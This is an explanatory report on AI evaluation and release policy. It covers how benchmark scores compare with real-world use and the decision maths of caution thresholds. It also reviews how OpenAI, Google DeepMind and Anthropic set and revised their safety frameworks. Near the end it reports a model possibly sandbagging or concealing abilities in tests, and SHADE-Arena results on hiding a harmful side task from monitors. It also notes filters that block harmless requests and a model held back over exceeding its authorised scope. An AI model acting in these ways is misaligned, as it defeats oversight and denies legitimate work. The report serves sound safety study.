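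The adjustment adds uncertainty that METR's intervals leave out. The 68% baseline comes from 47 human fixes, so its margin of error is about plus or minus 13 points. Across that range, the adjusted score for a model with 34% of its fixes accepted would run from 42% to 62%. Without any adjustment, the average gap between automated and maintainers' scores was 35 points, so the finding that automated scores are too high doesn't depend on the exact baseline. It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. METR estimated that maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than automated ones, but the estimate shrank and was no longer statistically significant when the analysis included only the best model of each period.

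METR does not conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code, because each model had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer usually gets comments and tries again. The models are also about a year or more behind current ones, so the finding that half of passing fixes are unacceptable may no longer hold.

Newer benchmarks try to measure acceptability directly. Cognition, which makes coding agents, launched FrontierCode in June 2026, and *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presents it as the first benchmark to measure whether a maintainer would merge the code. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a fix has to pass hidden tests and satisfy a checklist, written by maintainers, that covers correctness, damage to existing features, style and the project's conventions. Version 2.0 followed on October 27. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on it, the best result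 in the comparison Anthropic published in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*.

Cognition picks hard problems, so that score doesn't mean maintainers would reject half of Fable 5.2's everyday work. The score also can't be compared with the results of METR's study, which used easier problems and people's actual verdicts. A checklist is cheaper and more consistent than asking maintainers each time, but a maintainer might still reject code that satisfies every point on it. To test the checklist, maintainers could review a sample of the fixes without seeing its results.

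### Whether developers work faster

Even acceptable code doesn't save time if it takes too long to get. In early 2025, METR tested this with 16 experienced developers working on projects they had known for years. It randomly assigned their tasks to be done with or without AI, and most developers used the coding tool Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Davison reports in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. At the time, the best models could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own.

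This result is now out of date. METR began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025 and published estimates from it in February 2026 (METR, 2026). The estimated change in time per task with AI was −18% (interval −38% to +9%) for developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and −4% (interval −15% to +9%) for newly recruited developers. Both intervals include zero, but METR thinks AI was likely speeding developers up by late 2025.

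The real gain was probably larger than these estimates. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains that more developers were declining to take part because they did not want to work without AI. If the people who benefit most refuse to do half their tasks without AI, the trial measures only those who benefit less. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which changed who took part. Some developers now ran several agents at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task had taken.

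METR has since tried a design that doesn't require anyone to give up AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants spent eight hours making the same program run faster. METR randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

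This is good evidence that better models can save people time on this kind of task. It is less useful for predicting the gain on other work, because anyone can check a program's running time in seconds, while most code takes longer to judge. The pilot also can't show how much either model helps compared with no AI, but a company considering an upgrade mainly needs to compare the two models.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

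In biology, developers and governments want to know whether a model's high scores mean it could help an amateur do dangerous work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial so far of novices doing physical laboratory work with and without AI.

From June to August 2025, researchers had 153 people with little or no laboratory experience work on five tasks chosen to represent skills that someone could misuse. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly chose 77 to have access to leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, while the other 76 had the internet without AI. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so those filters can't explain the result.

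Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true success rate without AI is 6.6%, that interval corresponds to a rate of about 1.6% to 17% with AI. The trial therefore provides no evidence that AI helped people complete all three tasks, but it does not rule out that AI more than doubled the success rate.

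Low completion rates are the main reason for the wide interval. The researchers had planned for about 19% of people to succeed without AI and 40% with it. At the lower rates they saw, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

Other results suggest that the models helped a little. People with AI had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, more people with AI than without it reached the step. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

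The models' benchmark scores had suggested a bigger effect. Hong and colleagues think novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next, whereas experts write benchmark questions in precise technical terms. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could check. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source, perhaps because watching someone work teaches manual skills better than text does.

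A second study suggests that the physical work is an obstacle. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without AI on eight sets of biology problems solvable at a computer. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (interval 2.63 to 6.87). Both studies used novices who had to work out how to use the models, so inexperience with AI can't fully explain the weak laboratory result. But the problems differed between the studies in many other ways, and the models alone often did better than the novices who used them.

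Neither study establishes what a novice could do with a current model. For most of the laboratory trial, the newest models were from the first half of 2025. GPT-5 arrived only on day 28, and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. Models have improved a great deal since, and people have become more used to working with them. The trial may therefore understate the risk, and Hong and colleagues warn against using it as a worst-case estimate. It may also overstate the risk in some ways, because it left out obstacles of a real attempt, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory. A developer can't use this trial to show that its latest model is safe.

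### The cost of checking

A simple calculation shows how the same success rate can save time in one job and waste it in another. Suppose a worker asks a model to do a task, checks the result, and does the task by hand if the result is wrong. The expected time is

$$T = t_{\text{ask}} + t_{\text{check}} + (1-p)\,t_{\text{hand}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that the result is acceptable. The model saves time only if

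$$p > \frac{t_{\text{ask}} + t_{\text{check}}}{t_{\text{hand}}}$$

Take a task that takes 60 minutes by hand and 10 minutes to explain to the model:

| Time to check | Acceptable results | Expected time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 60% | 54 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 30% | 72 minutes |
| 40 minutes | 60% | 74 minutes |

If 60% of a model's fixes pass automated tests but maintainers reject half of those, the second row applies and the team loses 12 minutes per task, even though it would have expected to save time based on the benchmark score. The formula assumes that workers catch every error and can't repair a faulty result. The model would be more useful if workers could repair its results quickly, but any errors they missed would create extra work later.

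People who know a lot about a task may gain less from a model than novices do. The developers in METR's first trial could do the tasks quickly by hand, which lowers $t_{\text{hand}}$. They also had knowledge of their projects that the model lacked, which raises the time needed to explain the task and correct the result. Missing context affects medical advice too. The chatbot AMIE did not have complete medical records and could not examine anyone, and reviewers rated the doctors' treatment plans as more practical and cost-effective than AMIE's.

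Checking can also slow down an entire organisation. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* describes an MIT and Wharton School study of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for sharing code. When developers used agents that write code alongside them, lines of code rose by 741%, proposed changes by 65% and software releases by only 20%. These percentages don't measure the value of the work, because extra code isn't necessarily useful and releases vary in size. But the researchers attribute the smaller increase at each stage to human bottlenecks, and testing and review still take people's time. A company held up by review would gain more from speeding it up than from using a model with a higher coding score.

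### When a test understates what people can do

Test scores can also understate how well a model would do in real work. In METR's study of maintainers, the models got none of the feedback that a team using them would normally give. Over-strict tests, like those OpenAI found in SWE-bench Verified, also lower scores. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any fix that failed the tests. When it checked 27 problems, it found one where a valid fix had failed, but the sample is too small to show that such errors are always rare.

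People can also contribute information that a model lacks. A nurse can notice that a patient is sweating and add this to the description, so a nurse and a model together may do better than either alone. But participants in the Oxford study and Zhang's experiment often did worse than the models by themselves, so this improvement isn't automatic.

Studies of real use become outdated quickly, because it takes months to recruit people, run a trial and publish the results, and by then better models are available. A manager who rejected coding agents in 2026 because of the 19% slowdown METR measured would have relied on evidence about models from before mid-2025. Someone who dismissed the risk in biology because of the laboratory trial would be making the same mistake, and the consequences would be worse if they were wrong.

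### What a local pilot adds and costs

An organisation can learn more about its own case from a pilot, a limited trial with its own staff and work. It first has to decide what to measure. Holmes and colleagues propose a process called context specification, in which the organisation interviews managers, users and people the system will affect, and reviews its policies and records. The result is a "Context Brief" covering how people will use the system, what decisions depend on the pilot, what remains uncertain and what evidence would help.

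The brief's example is the applicant-ranking tool mentioned earlier, which a rail operator with 1,000 employees is considering. Staff ask whether it saves time, whether they will lose skills by relying on it, whether it shifts liability to frontline workers, and who benefits. The brief turns each of these questions into something evaluators can observe. It also separates questions they can answer from the tool's output, such as whether its rankings favour one group, from those that require watching people work, such as whether managers look past the top few names.

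For the hospital, a brief might specify the time from arrival to the nurse's decision, the share of urgent patients placed too low in the queue, and how often nurses overrule the model. Writing these down first makes it harder to declare success afterwards based on whichever number improved. The hospital also needs a comparison group. If waiting times fall during the pilot because the hospital hired two more nurses, anyone comparing only the periods before and after would wrongly credit the model.

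Staff opinions are a poor substitute for measurement because people can misjudge their own speed, as the developers who believed they were faster did. METR (2026), which runs its own survey on gains from AI, considers surveys useful alongside other evidence but warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately.

A good pilot needs more cases than many organisations expect. Suppose a software team wants an 80% chance of detecting a 20% cut in the time per task. Task times vary a lot, so analysts usually compare their logarithms. If these have a standard deviation of 0.8, the team needs about

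$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 0.8^2}{(\ln 0.8)^2} \approx 200$$

tasks in each group, or 400 altogether. At two hours each, that is 800 hours of work. Most of this is work that the team would have done anyway, but someone has to assign the tasks at random, record the times and judge the quality, and half of the tasks must go ahead without the tool. Comparing similar tasks with each other would reduce the number needed.

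Pilots in medicine also need supervision to protect patients. In the AMIE study, a doctor watched every conversation live. This precaution was sensible but expensive, and it means the study tested the chatbot only with a doctor standing by. A clinic that removed the doctor to save money would be using a system that the study did not test.

Many organisations lack the resources to do all this, and their separate pilots are hard to compare because each measures different things. In *Real-World AI Evaluation*, Schwartz and Waters (2026) propose sharing the work through FRAME, a forum based at Virginia State University. FRAME is developing a "testing sandbox" in which large panels of people use commercial AI systems online for realistic tasks and describe how they used, adapted or abandoned them. A "metrics hub" would then turn the results into regular indicators of how useful a system is, how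 much extra effort it causes and how well it handles problems.

Shared trials would give a small organisation evidence of how people use a system, which benchmarks don't, without the cost of running its own large study. But the paper is a plan and does not yet show that the indicators predict what happens in a workplace. For high-stakes uses, the panels would do safe substitute tasks, so a hospital would still have to assume that its nurses behave like paid volunteers at home. The hospital could use FRAME's results to decide which systems to try and which problems to look for, then run a smaller pilot of its own on those problems.

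## Setting release thresholds when results are ambiguous

A pilot reduces the uncertainty about a model but rarely removes it, and someone still has to decide whether to deploy the model. The hospital can leave every triage decision to a nurse while it learns more. A developer that suspects its model could help someone build a weapon has a similar choice. It can release the model as it is, or be cautious by adding safeguards, restricting access or waiting.

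### When caution is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that the model is dangerous, $L$ the average loss from releasing a dangerous model without further protection, and $C$ the cost of caution. If caution would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when

$$pL > C, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \frac{C}{L}$$

If releasing a harmful model would do 20 times as much harm as delaying release, the cut-off for release is a 5% chance that the model is harmful. A developer that is 90% sure its model is harmless should therefore hold back, because the remaining 10% chance is above the cut-off.

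The loss from releasing a dangerous model is an average, because such a model doesn't always lead to disaster. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a disaster would cost $200 billion, and an unprotected dangerous model has a 10% chance of causing one. The average loss is $20 billion, so if caution costs $1 billion, it is worthwhile when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 5%. If the chance of disaster is only 1%, that cut-off rises to 50%. Nobody can measure the chance of disaster directly, so two careful people who agree on how likely the model is to be dangerous can still disagree about whether to release it.

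Caution delays sales and research, and filters block some legitimate work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives some idea of the scale of these effects. The company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its security. It also estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use being monitored.

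Caution may prevent only part of the loss. If it prevents half, the cut-off doubles to 10%, because the developer gets half as much protection for the same money.

### What a pass or a fail says about danger

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a model passes by succeeding at the dangerous task, so a pass is bad news. Suppose the developer starts with a 10% probability that its model is dangerous, based on forecasts and experience with earlier models. The test is one that 95% of dangerous models pass, but so do 50% of harmless ones. A model might answer difficult biology questions, for instance, without being able to guide a novice through the laboratory work. Out of 1,000 such models:

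| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 95 | 450 | 17% |
| Fail | 5 | 450 | 1.1% |

The last column is an application of Bayes' rule, which for a failed test gives

$$P(\text{dangerous} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{0.05 \times 0.10}{0.05 \times 0.10 + 0.50 \times 0.90} \approx 0.011$$

With a cut-off of 5%, failing the test justifies releasing a model, while passing calls for caution even though the model is still probably harmless. The test is good at ruling out danger, which means showing with enough confidence that a model is below a capability threshold, but poor at proving it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on how the company meets its legal duties, likewise states that some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but that passing them does not establish that it has.

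A fail is reassuring only if dangerous models rarely fail. Suppose the testers gave the model poor tools or too few attempts, so that only 60% of dangerous models would pass. Of the 1,000 models, 40 dangerous ones would now fail along with 450 harmless ones, so a model that fails would have an 8% chance of being dangerous. The developer still sees a failed test, but it no longer supports release. If the poor tools also cut the pass rate of harmless models from 50% to 30%, the chance would still be 6%.

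The starting probability also matters. If the developer thinks a much stronger model has a 40% chance of being dangerous, the probability is still about 6% after the model fails even the well-run test. That test can clear a model only if the starting probability is below about 34%. A result that justified releasing one generation of models may therefore be too weak to justify releasing the next.

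### Safety margins

A developer can allow for measurement error and later gains in capability by setting its threshold below the score considered dangerous. Say experts think a model becomes dangerous at a score of about 80% on some test. Chance could lower the measured score by 4 points, better elicitation after release could add 10 points, and further training before the next test could add 6. The developer would then set the threshold at 60%.

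Lowering the alarm threshold catches more dangerous models and flags more harmless ones. If it raised the pass rates in the example to 99% for dangerous models and 70% for harmless ones, a model that failed would have only a 0.4% probability of being dangerous. But out of every 1,000 models tested, 630 harmless ones would set off the alarm instead of 450. The choice of margin therefore depends on the same comparison of loss and cost as the choice of cut-off.

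A margin also depends on the accuracy of the forecast behind it. Anthropic's first policy on dangerous capabilities called for a "6x scaling buffer" to leave room for models to grow in scale between tests. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) records that the tests in one domain were not designed to establish this buffer. Staff had no method for confidently predicting what a larger model could do, so they relied on observation and rough predictions. The company considered the risk minimal at the time because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but expected that it might need quantitative predictions later.

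OpenAI builds in a margin in another way. Under its governance framework, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced such a judgement about its Astra model in August, and the company tightened its controls before it had finished testing. This approach puts the burden of proof on showing that a model is below the threshold. However, "cannot rule out" needs a number to be a firm rule, because no test can reduce the probability that a model has crossed the threshold to zero. Two developers could both use the phrase even if one requires a probability below 5% and the other requires one below 0.1%.

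### When another test is worth the delay

A developer with an ambiguous result can run a deeper study, but it is worth the cost and delay only if some possible result would change the release decision.

The model that passed the first test has a 17% probability of being dangerous. If caution costs $1 billion and releasing a dangerous model causes an average loss of $20 billion, the developer should pay for caution. But the developer might first be able to run a second study that 90% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones pass, with errors unrelated to those of the first test. The model has a 76% chance of failing this study, which would cut the probability of danger to 2.3% and allow release. If it passes, the probability rises to 65% and the developer still pays for caution.

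| | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Caution now | $1,000 million |
| Study, then decide | $588 million ($349 million from dangerous models that the study misses, $239 million from caution) |

The developer should therefore run the study if the study and the delay together cost less than about $410 million. If the model had failed the first test, the same study would be worth at most about $90 million, because the developer would probably release the model either way. If the probability had already reached 65%, another test like the first would be pointless, because even a fail would leave the probability at 16%, well above the cut-off.

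These figures are too optimistic if the two tests share a weakness. A model that conceals its abilities in an automated test may also conceal them in front of experts, so a second failure would add little evidence to the first. A good study can also finish too late to settle a decision about newer models, as the laboratory trial with novices did.

### How OpenAI's Preparedness Framework works

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches Critical if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process without people. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before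 it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them during development.

The route from a test to a release has five steps:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on every covered model. It sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores that suggest the model may have reached a capability threshold. Testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that hardly ever refuses.
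2. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders from different parts of the company. If it needs more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study, testing by experts or an outside evaluation.
3. The group judges whether the model has crossed the threshold. It considers all the evidence, including how sound the tests were, so no score decides the matter automatically.
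4. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group reviews a report on the safeguards. The report lists the ways in which severe harm could happen, the protection against each, how well it works and what risk remains. The group can recommend release, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose other conditions.
5. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the decision. Leadership can decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

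OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows why the second step matters. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of writing attacks for known software flaws, but some of the answers might have leaked into its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts test the model on a well-protected browser and operating system. The conclusion that Astra was Critical rested on all of this evidence.

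The framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but it does not state what probability of danger OpenAI would accept or how much remaining risk is too much. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the second version for explaining more clearly how tests and safeguards fit together. But it objects that the sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about how sure OpenAI has to be, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". The objection is serious because two groups of reviewers could follow every step correctly and reach opposite decisions on the same evidence.

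That second version, dated April 15, 2025, appears to be the latest full text, although parts of it are out of date. In it, OpenAI wrote that it would halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, and that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said it needed an approach that went beyond the framework, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was in progress. Two weeks later, OpenAI declared Astra the first Critical model. It had described the new safeguards in separate announcements.

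OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, adds a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before public release. These reviews address a weakness of the older framework's High threshold, which called for safeguards against misuse mainly at the point of release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, a practice from fields such as aviation and nuclear power in which a company makes a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough. During training, when OpenAI is less sure how a model will behave, it relies more on isolation and monitoring.

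### How Google DeepMind defines its thresholds

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, including version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, whose thresholds are called Critical Capability Levels. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. The framework has separate levels for misuse, for speeding up AI research, and for misalignment, where the model pursues goals its developers did not intend.

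The first level for weapons applies when a model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. This wording is closer to the decision rule than OpenAI's, because expected harm depends on the model's ability, how many people would try, and what damage they would do. It is also harder to test, because a score on biology questions is some evidence of whether a model can help a novice, but not of how many novices want to build a weapon.

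The companies also disagree about which dangers need a threshold. Google DeepMind's framework includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the risks need society-wide solutions. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepted that many aspects of persuasion call for a societal response but thought this did not excuse OpenAI. OpenAI's later governance framework covers manipulation, but the company describes its approach there as exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing before release.

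### Anthropic's "zone of ambiguity"

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. In it, Anthropic committed to introducing stricter safeguards if a model exceeded a described level of ability. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable.

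On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced this with version 3. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) says it had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act. But the thresholds were far more ambiguous than it expected. Some models had clearly approached a threshold, but Anthropic could not tell whether they had passed it.

Biology is its main example of this "zone of ambiguity". Anthropic's models pass most of the tests that the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that a given model poses little risk. The tests are also too weak to show that the risk is high.

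In the Bayes example, half of harmless models fail the test, so a developer can clear many of them. As models learn more biology, the share of harmless models that pass might rise from 50% to 90%. Few models would then fail, and passing would raise the probability of danger only from 10% to 10.5%. That probability is enough reason to add safeguards if the cut-off is 5%, which fits what Anthropic did. But it is a poor argument for asking a rival or a government to do the same, since the model is still probably harmless.

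Similar doubts had arisen earlier in February about whether Claude Opus 4.6 could automate AI research. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for doing so, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

Ambiguity was only one reason for the rewrite. Anthropic also pointed to slow government action and to safeguards that a single company might be unable to provide. It cited a RAND report that called security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its highest levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

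Version 3 made three main changes:

- Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry.
- It began publishing a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals that it grades in public. The goals are not binding.
- It promised a risk report every three to six months. Each one has to explain how capabilities, possible threats and safeguards fit together and assess the overall risk. In some circumstances, outside experts must review it.

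Anthropic has revised the policy four times since. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the AI research threshold means doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity. It also stated that Anthropic remains free to pause development even when the policy does not require it. Later that month, version 3.2 allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps govern the company, to request external reviews and gave it a say in who conducts them. Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps the roadmap, the risk reports and the separate recommendations for industry.

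Judging whether the threshold for AI research has been met now depends partly on forecasts. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a financial filing of November 10 in which Anthropic says it has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, says that this model has not met it, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the filing is about the company's progress and the system card is about a single model.

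A company that waits for proof of rapid acceleration may have little time left to respond, so it makes sense to act on a forecast as a safety margin. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic admits it has not always noticed a significant acceleration immediately and could miss one again. But a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a test result.

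### The case for fixed thresholds

A company that makes money from a release should not be free to choose its standard of evidence on the day of the decision. In the Bayes example, a model that passed the test had a 17% probability of danger, based on a starting probability of 10%. If the developer's leaders persuade themselves, without new evidence, that 2.5% was a better starting point, the result falls to 4.6%, just below the cut-off, and they can release the model. Nobody can prove that 2.5% is wrong.

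If the company had instead promised publicly to add safeguards to any model that scored above 60%, its leaders could not release an unprotected model that scored 65% without breaking that promise. Staff would also know what to build long before the test. Anthropic says its original thresholds worked this way and led it to develop better filters for weapons-related content. It put its stricter safeguards into operation in May 2025. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar ones.

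Companies can rewrite fixed thresholds too, as the history of all these policies shows. Anthropic restructured its policy before reaching the higher levels, and presents the change as being open about what one company can achieve. A critic could reply that a commitment means little if the company withdraws it before it becomes hard to keep. Still, changing a written rule leaves a record that others can criticise, which a more lenient judgement may not.

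### The case for overall judgement

Supporters of judgement can reply that a rigid rule is only as reliable as the test it depends on. With a margin of error of 4 points, scores of 59% and 61% are practically the same result, but a 60% limit would allow release at one score and block it at the other. If the answers leaked or the testers used poor tools, anyone following the rule must still act on the faulty score. A reviewer who knows about the fault can discount the score and look for better evidence.

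Reviewers can also respond to a danger that has no written threshold. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised scope and on how it told users about its work. A rule based only on biology and hacking scores would not have stopped that release.

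The same decision illustrates the main objection to judgement, that the outcome depends on who judges. OpenAI's leadership appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group and can decide without the group. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits OpenAI for holding the model back but argues that a private company should not make that decision. The argument applies equally to fixed thresholds that the company writes itself.

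Most companies' policies fall between the two positions. METR found that nine of the twelve policies included capability thresholds, but most did not rely heavily on numbers. The exceptions were xAI and Magic, whose policies emphasised quantitative benchmarks. Microsoft chose descriptive thresholds because it considered flexibility important while the science is young.

Anthropic's experience is good evidence that a single fixed score isn't enough to make the decision. It is weaker evidence for giving up binding commitments, because a company can commit in advance to more than a score. It could commit to adding safeguards whenever a model passes the automated test, and to lifting them only if the model then fails a deeper study whose pass mark it had also set in advance. The company could use its judgement to add protection at any time, but could remove it only with new evidence. In the example,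 this rule would delay 450 harmless models out of 1,000 until the deeper study cleared most of them. That delay is worth accepting because a loss would be 20 times as bad as the burden of caution.

A company's non-binding goals can also be specific enough to check. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes a goal to find at least as many serious ways around its weapons filters as all the participants in its public reward programme combined. Anthropic built an automated system to find them, compared the results with its reward programmes from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Outsiders can see the goal and its deadline, but Anthropic set the goal and graded the result itself, and nothing in the roadmap obliges it to delay a release if it misses a goal.

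### Adjusting safeguards to what rivals do

Developers also disagree about whether a rival's conduct should change their own standards. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements in an area if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

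The argument for such a clause is that caution should be judged by the harm it prevents. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model would cause an average loss of $20 billion if no similar model existed, but a rival's unprotected model already exposes the world to 80% of that loss. Holding back would then prevent only the remaining $4 billion. If caution still costs $1 billion, the probability of danger needed to justify it rises from 5% to 25%, so a model with a 17% probability of being dangerous could be released. People who defend computer systems may also need the better model to protect themselves from attackers who use the rival's.

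The 80% figure is the weak point in this argument. A developer has to estimate it under commercial pressure, usually without access to the rival's model or its full safeguards, and benefits from a high estimate. A more capable model may also make attacks possible that the rival's model does not. If several developers each stay only slightly more protective than the least careful one, the least careful one in effect sets the standard for all of them. OpenAI wrote its last condition "to avoid a race to the bottom", but the condition does not prevent this result because it only stops OpenAI from being the least protective developer.

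Anthropic deals with rivals partly by separating its own plans from its advice to the industry, and version 3.4 has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. The separation reflects how much more harm developers can prevent if they all wait. A developer that waits while others release similar models may bear all the disadvantages of waiting and prevent little harm. A company can therefore honestly set a higher cut-off for itself than the one it recommends for everybody. Publishing both at least lets others see the gap. It also gives governments a reason to set a common standard, since no company can close the gap by changing only its own policy.

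## How developers released, restricted or withheld particular models

Anthropic and OpenAI have both had to decide how to handle models whose test results did not settle whether release was safe. Their decisions since May 2025 range from a release with extra safeguards to a launch that OpenAI called off shortly before it was due.

### Claude Opus 4: stronger safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and could not rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with weapons. The tests also did not show that it had, and Epoch AI criticized them for this.

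Anthropic released the model with ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) safeguards, the stronger protections its policy required above the threshold. The decision was easier because the company had prepared for it, publishing a plan in October 2024 with four layers of protection: adjusting limits for vetted users, filtering requests and answers in real time, monitoring conversations more thoroughly afterwards, and responding quickly to new jailbreaks. A developer without such preparations would have had to delay the release or release the model without these protections.

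Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes the filters' commercial cost in a reply to a critic, which thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. The filters are designed to miss very few dangerous requests, so they also block a significant number of harmless ones. Biologists joke about how restrictive the filters are, and competitors advertise their own models as more permissive. Amodei still defends the filters because Anthropic has seen worrying results in trials of whether its models help people with biology, and has blocked possible attempts at misuse.

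Anthropic also left the filters off for its contractors' chats from May 2025 until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Contractors are a much smaller group than the public, so this does not mean that just anyone could get around the filters. But a test of how well the filters stop attacks covers only conversations that pass through them, so its results would not apply to these chats.

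These safeguards were meant to address misuse by people. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed what the models Anthropic had deployed by summer 2025 might do on their own. It judged that the risk of autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a catastrophe was very low, but "not fully negligible". The report was practice for a duty Anthropic expected to face with more capable models.

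### Claude Opus 4.6: a threshold that tests could no longer settle

In February 2026, Anthropic had to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate entry-level AI research. If it could, Anthropic's policy required a written case that identified the main risks from misaligned goals and explained how the company had reduced them.

Several tests relevant to those risks were hard to interpret. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of the system card, thezvi found that testers had not brought out the model's full ability in a test of whether it could choose good moments for harmful acts, and that the shortfall was large enough to undermine their confidence in the result. Another test, SHADE-Arena, measures whether a model can carry out a harmful side task without getting caught. Opus 4.6 was much better than Opus 4.5 at keeping the side task out of its written reasoning, but it did worse in the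 test's two other conditions. Anthropic was confident that the lower scores were real and not due to sandbagging. thezvi was less sure, because the card did not explain the basis for that confidence.

Anthropic decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold and released it with ASL-3 safeguards, but admitted that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. The decision about the threshold was less important because Anthropic had committed, when it launched Opus 4.5, to writing a sabotage risk report for every clearly more capable frontier model. It wrote the Opus 4.6 report to the standard that would have applied above the threshold, and concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible".

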